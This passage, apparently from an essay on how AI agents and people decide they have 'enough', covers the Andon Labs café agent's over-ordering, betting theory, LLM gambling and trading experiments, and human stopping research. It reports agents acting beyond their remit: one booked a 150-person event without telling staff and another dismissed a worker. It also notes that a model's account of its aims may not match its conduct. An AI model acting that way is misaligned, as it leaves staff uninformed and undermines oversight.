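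A newsvendor problem doesn't require a long memory, because leftovers are worthless and each day starts with no stock. The prompt also states the costs. So these models had the information that the café agent may have lacked, and they still failed to use it properly. Their errors also don't look like an appetite for stock, which would have raised the high-margin orders too.

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* reports that LLM agents playing the beer game, like people, do not fully account for stock they have ordered but not yet received, which contributes to the bullwhip effect. The effect is smaller when agents can negotiate with each other. LLM agents' orders also vary widely between runs of the same game, and *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* finds that this variation persists even when customer demand and the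 state of the stock are held fixed. A single large order is therefore weak evidence about an agent's goals, since the same agent in the same position might have ordered much less on another run.

One response has been to cap the agents' budgets so that they can't over-order in a panic. An owner can also state a limit in the instructions. When Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a vending machine in Anthropic's office, its instructions, quoted in Willison (2025), stated that the inventory fits about 30 of each product and added, "Do not make orders excessively larger than this." The limit is sensible, but it applies to each order rather than the total, so an agent that has forgotten its last order can place ten in two days without exceeding it.

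### The café in Stockholm

Mona's purchases at the Andon Café show several of these failures at once. Brooks (2026) reported in *The barista is human*, for the Associated Press, that Andon Labs had told the agent to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself. Andon Labs blamed the ordering problems on forgotten past orders.

That explanation fits the ten orders in 48 hours very well, and the 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves fairly well, but it doesn't fit two other purchases. In Andon Labs' own account, quoted by Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because the fresh ones for the sandwiches kept spoiling. A perfect record of past orders would have prevented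 neither purchase. Mona considered spoilage when it bought the canned tomatoes, but not whether anyone would want them in a sandwich.

The baristas put Mona's oddest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. The napkins there may have been a reasonable purchase, since they keep for years and a large batch saves on delivery costs. Missed order deadlines seem more damaging. PYMNTS reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's cut-off five times in the first two weeks and had to place expensive emergency orders through a grocery service.

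Odd purchases probably explain only a small part of the spending. Mona's early task list included a $13,000 deposit, and if that came out of the same budget, it would account for most of the roughly $16,000 spent by mid-May.

Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, and the café then had the opposite problem, too little stock. When a columnist visited for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the agent was checking the stock down to the box and asking why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. Mona hadn't ordered any buns from suppliers, and most of the rest of the menu was missing too. A screen on the wall showed that the café had 18,486 kronor left of its starting 300,000 (about $28,000, though the Associated Press reported $21,000).

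One visit can't establish that GPT-5.5 aims to hold less stock than Gemini. The café had nearly run out of money, with only about $1,700 left, so the agent may have been short of cash rather than satisfied with its stock. It may also have forgotten to order. Mona booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and gave up a game of chess because it couldn't remember where the pieces were. As the table of tins shows, an agent with a faulty count can also over-order and then stop ordering without any change in how much stock it aims to hold.

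The café would have lost money even with better ordering. Tuutti (2026) reported in November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that it makes fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model match or exceed the café's revenue. Every decision about stock adds to those fees, so an agent that ignores them could easily spend more on counting stock than the stock is worth.

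### Missing preference or missing count

Giving Mona a preference for having just enough stock would probably not have fixed its over-ordering. Suppose its payoff had been highest at 500 gloves. If it believed it had none, it would buy 500, forget them and buy 500 more, and after six rounds it would have 3,000. Satiation depends on what the agent thinks it has, so it can't limit the purchases of an agent that has lost count. It could even do harm if it discouraged the agent from restocking something that customers had started to want.

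Evidence unrelated to ordering also supports the memory explanation. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, the agent in Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. A desire for more stock can't explain that lapse or the chess game. When the columnist asked Mona whether it wanted the café to make tons of money, it replied that the café needed profit to survive but that it didn't want to pursue profit greedily. This is weak evidence either way, since a model's description of its aims may not match what it does.

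A proper test would change one thing at a time. Andon Labs could first give the agent an accurate list of stock on hand and on order before each purchase, without changing its goal. If the over-ordering stopped, the cause was memory. If it continued, the next step would be to tell the agent the cost of storage, spoilage and tied-up cash for each item. An agent that still bought too much of both high-margin and low-margin goods would be the first good candidate for a missing preference. Each version would need many runs, because orders vary so much by chance. The runs would also need the same starting cash, which differed when GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini at the café.

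*STOCKTAKE* (2026) is designed to measure the gap between what an LLM agent perceives and what it does. *MANGO Arena* (2026) puts an LLM agent in charge of each company in a supply chain, and blocks and logs every attempt to break the rules. These logs could show whether an agent keeps trying to exceed a stock limit it knows about.

The evidence so far points more to errors in remembering stock and calculating costs than to an appetite for more. The likeliest remedy is to have ordinary software keep the count and compute the reorder point s and the order-up-to level S, while the agent estimates demand and checks for practical constraints, such as the café's lack of a stove.

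## Trading towards a target

The shop's spare cash doesn't spoil like bread or need shelf space like tins, so storage doesn't limit how much of it the agent should hold. For an agent that trades with this cash, the figure that counts as "enough" has to come from its payoff or its owner. How the designer writes that figure into the agent affects both when it stops and how much risk it takes before then.

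Suppose the agent has $60 and the target is $100. The only investment available is an even-money bet, in which the agent wins or loses the amount it stakes. The chance of winning is 0.45, and the agent can bet as often as it likes.

### Who takes a bad bet

Each dollar staked loses ten cents on average, so an agent that maximises expected wealth refuses to bet. An agent with a logarithmic payoff refuses too, because losing a dollar lowers its payoff slightly more than winning a dollar raises it. An agent whose payoff is capped at $100 also refuses, because it values dollars below the cap as the wealth maximiser does and gains nothing from winning dollars above it.

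For the threshold agent, anything short of $100 is worth nothing, so it has nothing to lose by betting. It immediately stakes $40, two-thirds of its money, because that is the amount it needs to reach $100. The capped agent never bets, although it faces the same odds and also counts $100 as enough.

If the first bet loses, the threshold agent stakes its last $20, and it continues in the same way, always betting everything it has or everything it still needs, whichever is smaller. This is called *bold play*. Let P(x) be the chance of reaching $100 from x dollars. Then:

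- P(60) = 0.45 + 0.55 × P(20)
- P(20) = 0.45 × P(40)
- P(40) = 0.45 × P(80)
- P(80) = 0.45 + 0.55 × P(60)

Substituting each line into the one above gives P(60) = 0.5001 + 0.0613 × P(60), so P(60) is about 0.533.

With $1 bets, P(x) = 0.45 × P(x + 1) + 0.55 × P(x − 1). Rearranging this shows that each extra dollar raises the chance of success by 0.55/0.45, or 1.222, times as much as the dollar before it. The chance from $60 is the sum of the first 60 of these steps divided by the sum of all 100:

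(1.222⁶⁰ − 1) / (1.222¹⁰⁰ − 1) ≈ 0.0003

That is about one chance in 3,000. The difference arises because bold play stakes about $67 in total, on average, before it ends, while $1 bets stake about $600, and each dollar staked loses ten cents on average. No method could have more than a 0.6 chance of reaching the target, because bets at bad odds can't raise the agent's average wealth above $60.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved the general result in *How to Gamble If You Must*. As Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011) summarise it in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, bold play gives the best chance of reaching a goal when each bet wins with probability one-half or less, and the smallest possible bets are best when that probability is one-half or more. However, according to Schweinsberg in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, bold play need not be best if the chance of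 winning depends on how much money the gambler has.

### When the odds are good

Now suppose the chance of winning is 0.55. The wealth maximiser stakes everything on every bet. After ten bets its average wealth is about $156, but it has a 99.75% chance of holding nothing and a 0.25% chance of holding $61,440.

The logarithmic agent would never do this, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If it stakes a fraction f of its wealth at net odds r (the profit on a winning dollar), a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + rf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. It therefore chooses f to maximise p ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), where p is the chance of winning. Setting the slope to zero gives

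f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r.

This is the *Kelly rule*, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. For an even-money bet it reduces to f = 2p − 1, or 10% here, so the agent stakes $6. If it keeps staking 10%, it typically has about $99 after 100 bets. If it staked 20% each time, its typical wealth would not grow.

If only one bet is available, the payoffs lead to these stakes:

| Payoff | Chance of winning 0.45 | Chance of winning 0.55 |
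|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth | Nothing | $60 |
| Logarithmic | Nothing | $6 |
| Capped at $100 | Nothing | $40 |
| Threshold at $100 | $40 or more | $40 or more |
| Set point at $100 | Nothing | $4 |

With unlimited time and good odds, the threshold agent becomes the most patient of all. Betting $1 at a time, it reaches $100 with probability 0.99999 after about 400 bets, whereas bold play would succeed only 67% of the time. A threshold payoff leads to reckless betting only when the odds are poor or time is short, so "have $100 by Friday" is a riskier instruction than "have $100".

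Taking a little longer can make reaching a target much more likely. In one of Ekhad and Zeilberger's examples, a gambler with $100 wants $200 and wins each bet with probability 0.6. Staking everything on one bet succeeds 60% of the time. Staking about a tenth of current wealth each time succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 bets, compared with 500 for $1 bets.

A weakness of the Kelly rule is that the agent has to estimate p. If it believes that p is 0.55 when it is 0.45, it keeps staking 10% and typically has about $13 left after 100 bets. In the experiments in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021), Kelly bettors went broke in 0.6% of runs when their forecasts were better than the bookmaker's, and in every run when they were not. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) note in *KellyBench* that Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, allowed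 for such errors by staking only a fraction of the Kelly stake.

### At the target and beyond

Once the capped and threshold agents reach exactly $100, they stop trading. Either would refuse a 99% chance of doubling its money, because the bet could lower its utility but not raise it. At $110, they are indifferent between keeping the extra $10 and staking it on a terrible bet, so the designer again needs a tie-break.

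A set-point payoff is worse for money. At $110, an agent with the payoff −(wealth − 100)² would stake $1 on the bet that wins 45% of the time, because it expects to lose and a loss would bring it closer to $100. The logarithmic agent doesn't react to the target. With good odds it stakes $10 at $100, more than it did at $60.

The agent might also raise its target after reaching it, but a target limits risk only if the agent then stops betting. Suppose the threshold agent reaches $100 at the bad odds and then decides that it needs $150. Bold play gets it from $100 to $150 with probability 0.60, so its chance of going from $60 to $150 in these two stages is only about 0.32. If it raises the target by half every time it succeeds, it will eventually lose everything.

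### Goals and loss limits in practice

Financial advisers use targets in *goal-based investing*, which divides a client's money by purpose. Each purpose, such as school fees or retirement, gets its own pot with a target amount, a date and an acceptable chance of falling short. If the shop needs $100 in a year and a safe account pays 4%, about $96 is enough today. Once the shop has that much, the agent can move the money into the account and stop trading. Many pension funds reduce risk more crudely, by moving from shares to bonds as retirement approaches, whether or not the saver has enough.

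When a client falls behind a target, a financial adviser will usually suggest saving more, waiting longer or accepting less. The threshold agent can't do any of these, so it can only try to catch up by making a bigger bet. Letting the agent report that it is going to miss the target may therefore help more than adjusting the target.

Traders also use limits on losses. A stop-loss order tells a broker to sell once a price falls to a certain level, and trading firms often make a trader stop after losing a certain amount. Suppose the owner of the $60 forbids the agent to let its balance fall below $50. The threshold agent still plays boldly, but with only $10 to risk. Its chance of reaching $100 falls from 0.53 to 0.15, and the most it can lose falls from $60 to $10. (In real markets, a price can jump past the limit before the sale goes through.)

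A designer can also build the floor into the payoff. An agent that maximises ln(wealth − 50) applies the Kelly fraction only to the $10 above the floor, so it stakes $1 at the good odds and nothing at the bad ones. Unlike the threshold agent with a loss limit, it has no reason to bet as much as the limit allows.

### Language models at a slot machine

LLM agents have no stated payoff, so we have to infer how a target affects them from their bets. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each and a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. Each dollar bet lost ten cents on average, the same as in the bad bet above. The models could stop at any time, and stopping immediately maximised expected wealth, though only some prompts stated the odds. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the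 other half the model chose the stake, from $5 upwards.

A second game offered three gambles and a safe exit. All the gambles lost money on average, and the riskiest had the same average loss as the safest. Some prompts told the model to set its own target first. The table shows how often each model went bankrupt:

| Model | Slot machine, $10 bets | Slot machine, own bets | Gambles, no target prompt | Gambles, own target |
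|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Part of the slot-machine gap arises because a model betting $10 at a time needs at least ten losses to lose $100. Lee and colleagues therefore ran three of the models with the same maximum bet in both conditions. The models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose their stakes, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum.

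A further test with Llama isolated the cause, which was the freedom to choose a new stake after a loss. When the game set every stake at $70, Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games, usually because it stopped after its first loss. When it chose a stake once and had to keep it, it went bankrupt in 5% of games. When it could choose again each round, it played about 16 rounds and went bankrupt in 85% of games, although its average bet was less than half the fixed $70 stake.

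Setting a target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate in the second game, from about 19% to 36% across the six models. Telling the models to maximise their reward made no clear difference in that game. With a target, models chose the riskiest gamble more often and raised their target during play in 25% to 37% of games, counting only targets they stated outright. Many replies from the two GPT models were cut off before the final decision, so their exact figures are less reliable, but bankruptcy also rose for Claude and Gemini, whose replies were complete.

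In one game Claude 3.5 Haiku had $66 left and wrote that it wanted "at least $100 by the end of the game", which is almost exactly the position of the threshold agent. A threshold payoff would explain why a model in this position keeps betting and prefers riskier gambles, but not why models raised their targets or bet the amounts they did. GPT-4o mini bet only $15 to $20 on average over 17 to 20 rounds on the slot machine, where it could bet up to $70. Making many moderate bets is a poor way to reach a target when the odds are bad, as the $1 example shows. The models seem to have treated the target as a reason to keep betting rather than a point at which to stop.

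This is fairly strong evidence that adding a target can make an LLM agent riskier. But the models chose these targets themselves, and a target of $100 or less would have meant stopping before the first bet. An owner who sets a modest target might see the opposite effect.

### Is it addiction?

The first version of this research went further than its current title, concluding that AI systems had developed "human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level", as quoted in *Will large language models become gambling addicts?* (2025), an economics blog post. The current version uses "addiction-like" only for a pattern of behaviour, and says it does not imply craving or withdrawal. Clinicians diagnose gambling disorder from behaviour that persists over months and harms a person's life, whereas the models played short games with nothing carried over from one to the next.

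Imitation is another plausible explanation. Models are trained on a lot of text about gamblers who chase their losses, and a prompt about a casino may lead them to imitate it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model research summaries that described loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, as a bias. The models then showed the bias, and more strongly when the summary reported a stronger effect in people.

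Lee and colleagues tested whether models imitate betting patterns by adding an example game to the prompt, in which a player either bet cautiously or kept raising the stakes. The escalating example clearly increased the bankruptcy rate in only one of six comparisons, where Gemini chose its own bets and the rate rose from 21% to 52%. This is evidence against copying from the prompt, but not against habits the models learned in training.

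Some of the behaviour may also be a failure to act on simple arithmetic. In a separate experiment, the researchers told models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. When models chose their own bets, the share of games ending in bankruptcy fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to zero for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for Llama. Addiction seems a less likely explanation for Gemini and Gemma, since a sentence of advice almost eliminated their bankruptcies.

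The models' talk of winning back losses is weaker evidence of what drove their behaviour than it seems. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled while role-playing people in different economic circumstances. Its behaviour followed the assigned role, but the emotions and risk scores it reported did not reliably explain its bets.

Lee and colleagues have some evidence from inside two of the models. They compared the internal states behind unusually large and small bets, and found that adding the difference to a model's state as it decided raised its bets. This shows that something inside the models influences stake size, but that would be true of any betting program, whether or not it was addicted.

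Whether the behaviour would appear outside a casino matters more to an owner than what it is called. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, measured 54 models and found that their choices between lotteries did not predict how risky their advice was on people's real dilemmas, though their answers to survey questions about risk did. Slot-machine results may be just as poor a guide to how an agent would handle a shop's spare cash. The six models in the slot-machine study are also small or old by current standards.

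### Betting seasons and trading contests

*KellyBench* is a longer test that comes closer to real trading. Agents bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season at real bookmakers' odds, with instructions to maximise the long-run growth of their money. They can build forecasting models and must place at least one bet, of as little as a penny, on each of 120 matchdays. The score is the change in the logarithm of wealth, so the Kelly rule is the right way to size bets.

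All five models that Grady and colleagues tested lost money on average, from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 runs ended with nothing. The main cause was poor forecasting, but bad stake sizes made the losses worse. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule for sizing bets, yet in seven runs the agent wrote code for the rule and never used it when betting. One Kimi run ended with the agent accidentally betting about £114,000, 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton (balances are scaled to a £100,000 start).

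One GPT-5.4 run concluded that it couldn't beat the bookmakers and bet pennies for the rest of the season. Under the Kelly rule, an agent with no advantage should bet nothing, but this agent had to bet something. It cut its stakes because it had worked out that the bets were bad, without having set an amount of money that would be enough.

Live trading contests provide less evidence about stopping, since they mostly rank models by profit. In the first season of Alpha Arena, in October and November 2025, the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. The contest tested whether a model could trade systematically with minimal guidance, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) later tested LLM agents in live currency markets, where Alibaba's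 Qwen made the most profit.

Such contests are usually short. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in May that Nof1 was preparing a second season in which models could search the web and think for longer. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that handing an LLM money and letting it run was "not a thing yet".

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the first season's final balances. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while the other four had between $4,126 and $5,799. DeepSeek had at one point been more than $13,000 ahead. If it had stopped for good at $20,000, it would have kept most of that gain, but a single run can't show whether such a rule would usually help. Stopping at $8,000 would have saved each of the four losing models roughly $2,000 or more, though it might also have stopped one of the winners during an early fall.

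## How people decide that they have enough

Some of the models in the gambling experiments raised their targets as they played. People change their targets too, and Simon included this in his 1955 theory of satisficing. If targets were fixed, a satisficer whose target was too high would never choose anything.

### A standard that moves

In Simon's theory, the aspiration level rises if good options are easy to find and, if they are scarce, falls until an option meets it. A searcher who finds nothing acceptable can also look for new options, and Simon called searchers who rely more on this "persistent". He gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds nobody could calculate. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the options given and tried to invent safer ones.

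Satisficing also saves a lot of computation. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game could go about 10²⁴ different ways. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he could choose after examining fewer than 100 lines of play.

A rule this simple works only if good options are common enough. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. Simon's 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, describes an animal that needs only food and wanders at random until it sees some. Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, each point branches into ten paths, and the animal can see three moves ahead. Each move brings 1,000 new points into view. If the animal can search for 100 moves before it has to head for food, the chance that it sees none,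 and therefore starves, is (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, or about 0.00005. If it can see only two moves ahead, the chance rises to about 0.37.

The German economist Reinhard Selten extended the theory to people with several goals that they can't weigh against each other. In *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1998), the decision-maker has an aspiration level for each goal and an order of urgency. Suppose the shop agent first aims for a weekly profit of $300 and 20 items on the menu. If some plan achieves both, the agent raises the more urgent goal by one step and checks again. It stops when it can't raise either goal without lowering the other. If no plan achieves the starting levels, it first lowers the goal it has chosen to compromise on.

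Suppose the best the shop can do is a profit of $400 with 20 menu items, $350 with 25 or $300 with 30. The agent ends at $400 and 20 items if profit is more urgent, and at $300 and 30 items if the menu is. Nobody has to choose weights for a payoff by deciding how many dollars a menu item is worth. But the agent keeps raising its goals for as long as it can, so Selten's procedure doesn't make it stop early.

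### Standards that come from search costs

Optimal stopping theory also gives a searcher a standard, but derives it from the odds of finding something better and the cost of further search. In an appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon worked out the lowest price a house seller should accept on each day. It equals the average price the seller would get by refusing that day's offers and choosing optimally from then on.

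For example, suppose the shop agent has three days to sell an old oven and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be any amount up to $1,000. On the third day it has to take whatever comes, which is $500 on average. So on the second day it should accept only offers above $500, which gives it an average of 0.5 × $750 + 0.5 × $500, or $625. On the first day, then, it should accept only offers above $625. The lowest offer it should accept falls as the deadline approaches, even if it learns nothing new about the market.

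If there is no deadline but each new offer costs c dollars to obtain, the best standard R is the price at which the average gain from one more offer equals its cost:

(1,000 − R)² / 2,000 = c

If each offer costs $80, R is $600. If each costs $20, R is $800. If offers cost nothing, R is $1,000 and the agent will search forever without buying. Software can often get another quote almost for free, so an agent that uses this rule needs a realistic price for its own computation and for the delay.

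A satisficing seller instead starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts the price. A single sale can't show which method a seller is using, so it helps to see how the seller's standard changes when the task changes.

Caplin, Dean and Martin tested this with New York University undergraduates in *Search and Satisficing* (2011). Each student chose from a list of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written out in words as three or seven additions and subtractions. In an ordinary version with no time limit, the students missed the largest amount 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round.

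In the main experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any time within two minutes. They earned whatever amount was selected at a random moment that was revealed only at the end of the round, so it was in their interest to switch to a better amount as soon as they found one. The researchers could therefore see which amounts students had rejected as not good enough, as well as what they finally chose.

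Most students moved from smaller amounts to larger ones, as people would if they worked out one option at a time. For the 68 students who clearly fitted this pattern, Caplin and colleagues estimated the amount at which they stopped searching:

| Options on the list | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These standards matched about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple, and 78% when they were complex. Random stopping would have matched 50%. Students who found a large amount early stopped early, so a fixed time limit did not explain the results.

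People's standards fell when each option took more work to evaluate, as optimal stopping predicts. But they also rose with the length of the list, which does not affect the optimal standard in the researchers' model. Standards should also have fallen during each round, because it became more likely that the paid moment had already passed, but the researchers found no evidence that they did. This behaviour looks more like a rule of thumb, adjusted roughly for difficulty, than a calculation. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they chose under time pressure, and also found a stopping rule that combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

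### Better jobs, less satisfaction

Some psychologists argue that people who settle for good enough are happier. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (2002), Schwartz, Ward and colleagues used a 13-statement questionnaire to measure how strongly people try to get the best. People with higher scores tended to report less happiness and satisfaction with life, and more regret and depression.

In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz followed students from 11 universities as they looked for their first jobs. Students with high maximising scores got starting salaries about 20% higher than the others, roughly $44,500 against $37,100, but they were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse during the search.

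Nenkov and colleagues (2008) found that the questionnaire combines three things: having high standards, searching through many alternatives and finding decisions difficult. Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) wrote a new scale that focused on wanting the best, and its scores were unrelated to life satisfaction. The unhappiness may therefore come from struggling to decide rather than from wanting the best.

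For an artificial agent, the salaries matter more than the feelings. If longer searches led to the better jobs, an agent that accepts the first adequate offer will earn less than it could have, as the students probably would have. The study can't establish that longer searches were the cause, since the students who searched hardest may also have been the strongest candidates. Avoiding regret is a real reason for a person to stop early, but unless a software agent has experiences of its own, its reason has to be that searching uses up the principal's resources.

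### More chocolate than they could eat

*Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) came closest to studying how people accumulate things they have no use for. The experiment had two five-minute phases (procedure quoted in MindBlog, 2013). In the first, participants could relax and listen to music, or press a key to interrupt it with a noise. After a certain number of noises they earned a chocolate, which they could eat only in the second phase. The screen showed how many chocolates they had earned.

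In an experiment described in Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), participants earned chocolates by listening to a noise like someone sawing wood. They knew in advance that they couldn't take leftover chocolates with them, which removed the usual reasons to save, such as emergencies or heirs. High earners had to hear the noise 20 times for each chocolate, and low earners had to hear it 120 times. The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, while the low earners earned 2.5.

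The researchers also described the experiment to a separate group and asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that the best number was four. Earning four required listening to 80 noises at the high rate and 480 at the low rate. The averages imply that participants listened to at least 214 and 300, respectively. High earners therefore did far more work than four chocolates required, while low earners stopped before they had four.

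Hsee and colleagues call this *mindless accumulation*, people's tendency to work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough. The participants had an accurate count in front of them but no figure to compare it with. Almost the reverse seems to have happened at the Stockholm café, where Mona apparently lost count of the gloves.

In a second experiment, participants earned jokes instead of chocolates. The computer then showed them all their jokes within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had no time to read them. The ideal number averaged 6.6. Participants who went straight to work earned 11.3 jokes. The researchers first asked another group how many they wanted, with no reward or penalty attached to the question. This group earned 6.9 jokes, nearly eliminating the excess, and reported being significantly happier.

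In the third experiment, participants earned a chocolate for every ten noises they listened to, and some had their earnings capped at 12 chocolates. At the cap, they got a message that they could earn no more, but they could keep listening to the noise. The capped group earned less, listened to less noise and more music, and rated themselves happier than the uncapped group. Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn't spend so much time working* reports that the capped group earned about nine chocolates on average. Some people therefore stopped well before the cap, possibly because they got tired or decided that they had enough.

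The cap also tests whether people pressed the key because five minutes of piano music is dull. The capped group could have kept pressing to relieve boredom after reaching the cap, but they mostly stopped. So the chocolates seem to have kept people working, even though many would be left behind.

These were short, artificial tasks, and Hsee presents the link to real careers only as a possibility. The conditions were also unusually favourable to a cap, because surplus chocolate had no value and the experimenters knew roughly how much people would eat. A shop owner who caps stock or profit may be much less certain about how much is needed and what a surplus would be worth.

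### Do taxi drivers stop at a target?

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence about when people stop working comes from taxi drivers. New York drivers who lease a cab typically pay a fixed fee for a 12-hour shift, keep the fares and can go home when they like. Camerer, Babcock, Loewenstein and Thaler (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, found that drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. They suggested that drivers aim for a daily income and stop for the day when they reach it.

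Stopping work each day at an income target would cost a driver money. Suppose he aims for $240 a day. At $40 an hour he stops after six hours, and at $24 an hour he stops after ten, so he earns $480 in 16 hours. If he worked eight hours on each day instead, he would earn $512. Shifting more of the 16 hours to the better-paid day would earn him still more.

A driver can behave like this without being satiated. *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014) tests the idea with a model in which each dollar below the target is worth 1 + α and each dollar above it is worth 1 − α. The driver also dislikes working, and dislikes each extra hour more than the last. He stops at the target if another hour's pay outweighs that dislike just below the target but not just above it. On a very bad day he stops before reaching the target, and on a very good day he keeps working after reaching it.

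The original finding came from three small samples of handwritten records, the largest covering 1,044 shifts. Hourly pay in such records is income divided by hours. If a driver writes down too many hours, the record shows a longer day with lower hourly pay, which can be mistaken for income targeting. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this by using other drivers' pay on the same day, and the two larger samples still showed hours falling by roughly 1% for each 1% rise in pay.

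Henry Farber spent years disputing the result. His first reply, *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), argued that the decision to stop should depend much more on hours already worked than on income. His *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008) found some sign of an income target, but the target varied substantially from day to day for the same driver, and drivers ended most shifts before reaching it.

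He then obtained electronic records of all New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013 and analysed a sample of more than five million shifts. Using other drivers' pay to correct for errors, he found that a 1% rise in hourly pay increased hours by about 0.37% on day shifts and 0.63% on night shifts. New drivers who responded less to pay were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed learned to work more when pay was better.

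Farber's formulas show why this is strong evidence against a fixed target. Suppose a dollar below the target matters twice as much to a driver as one above it, and that without a target, his hours would rise in proportion to hourly pay. He then stops exactly at the target whenever hourly pay is between about 13% below and 22% above what he expected. Citywide pay was within 10% of its expected level on more than 95% of days, so a driver with these preferences would have cut his hours on most of the days when pay was unexpectedly good. Farber's drivers generally worked longer on those days.

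Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They used more than 170 million New York trips from 2013 to study how the timing of earnings within a shift affects when drivers stop. For a driver who has worked eight and a half hours, earning 10% more over the day raises the probability of stopping by about 3%. If all the extra money comes in the last hour, the probability rises by 10%. Extra money from the first four hours has little or no effect.

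Their explanation is that the target moves during the shift. It adjusts for about 40% of a surprise in earnings within an hour and 90% within four. A driver who unexpectedly makes an extra $50 is therefore about $30 ahead of his target an hour later, and only $5 ahead after four hours. This is close to Simon's moving standard, on a scale of hours. It also explains why tests for a fixed daily target gave weak and inconsistent results.

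Some workers may still use a simpler target. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* (2022) looked at how individual drivers in Singapore responded when their bookings fell through, and supports income targeting. Dupas and Robinson, in *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya, many of whom treated the cash they needed that day as a target. They suggest that the work is so tiring that drivers are tempted to quit early. Drivers may therefore use the target to make themselves continue, in which case having a level of "enough" leads them to work more.

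### Does more income stop helping?

Even if people don't stop at a fixed income, extra income could eventually stop benefiting them. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 survey responses from Americans. People's daily feelings improved with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off, but their overall rating of their lives kept rising.

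Matthew Killingsworth (2021) used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, and found that their feelings did not level off as income rose. He and Daniel Kahneman then reanalysed the data, with Barbara Mellers as a facilitator, in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). Feelings levelled off, at around $100,000, only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. They kept improving with income among the rest, and improved faster above $100,000 among the happiest 30%.

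The original plateau came largely from the survey questions. In the 2010 survey, people answered yes or no to whether they had experienced certain feelings the day before, and most already gave the happiest possible answers. Their answers could therefore show a fall in misery but little further gain in happiness. A shop that measures customer satisfaction on a five-star scale can make the same mistake, because an average near five can't rise much even if customers would value a better service.

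For most people, feelings improved roughly in line with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income added about the same amount. As with the logarithmic agent, each extra dollar adds less than the one before but still adds something, so the finding gives a designer no natural figure at which to cap an agent's profit. The data compare people with different incomes, so they don't establish how much happier a given person would become by earning more.

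### Software that doesn't get tired

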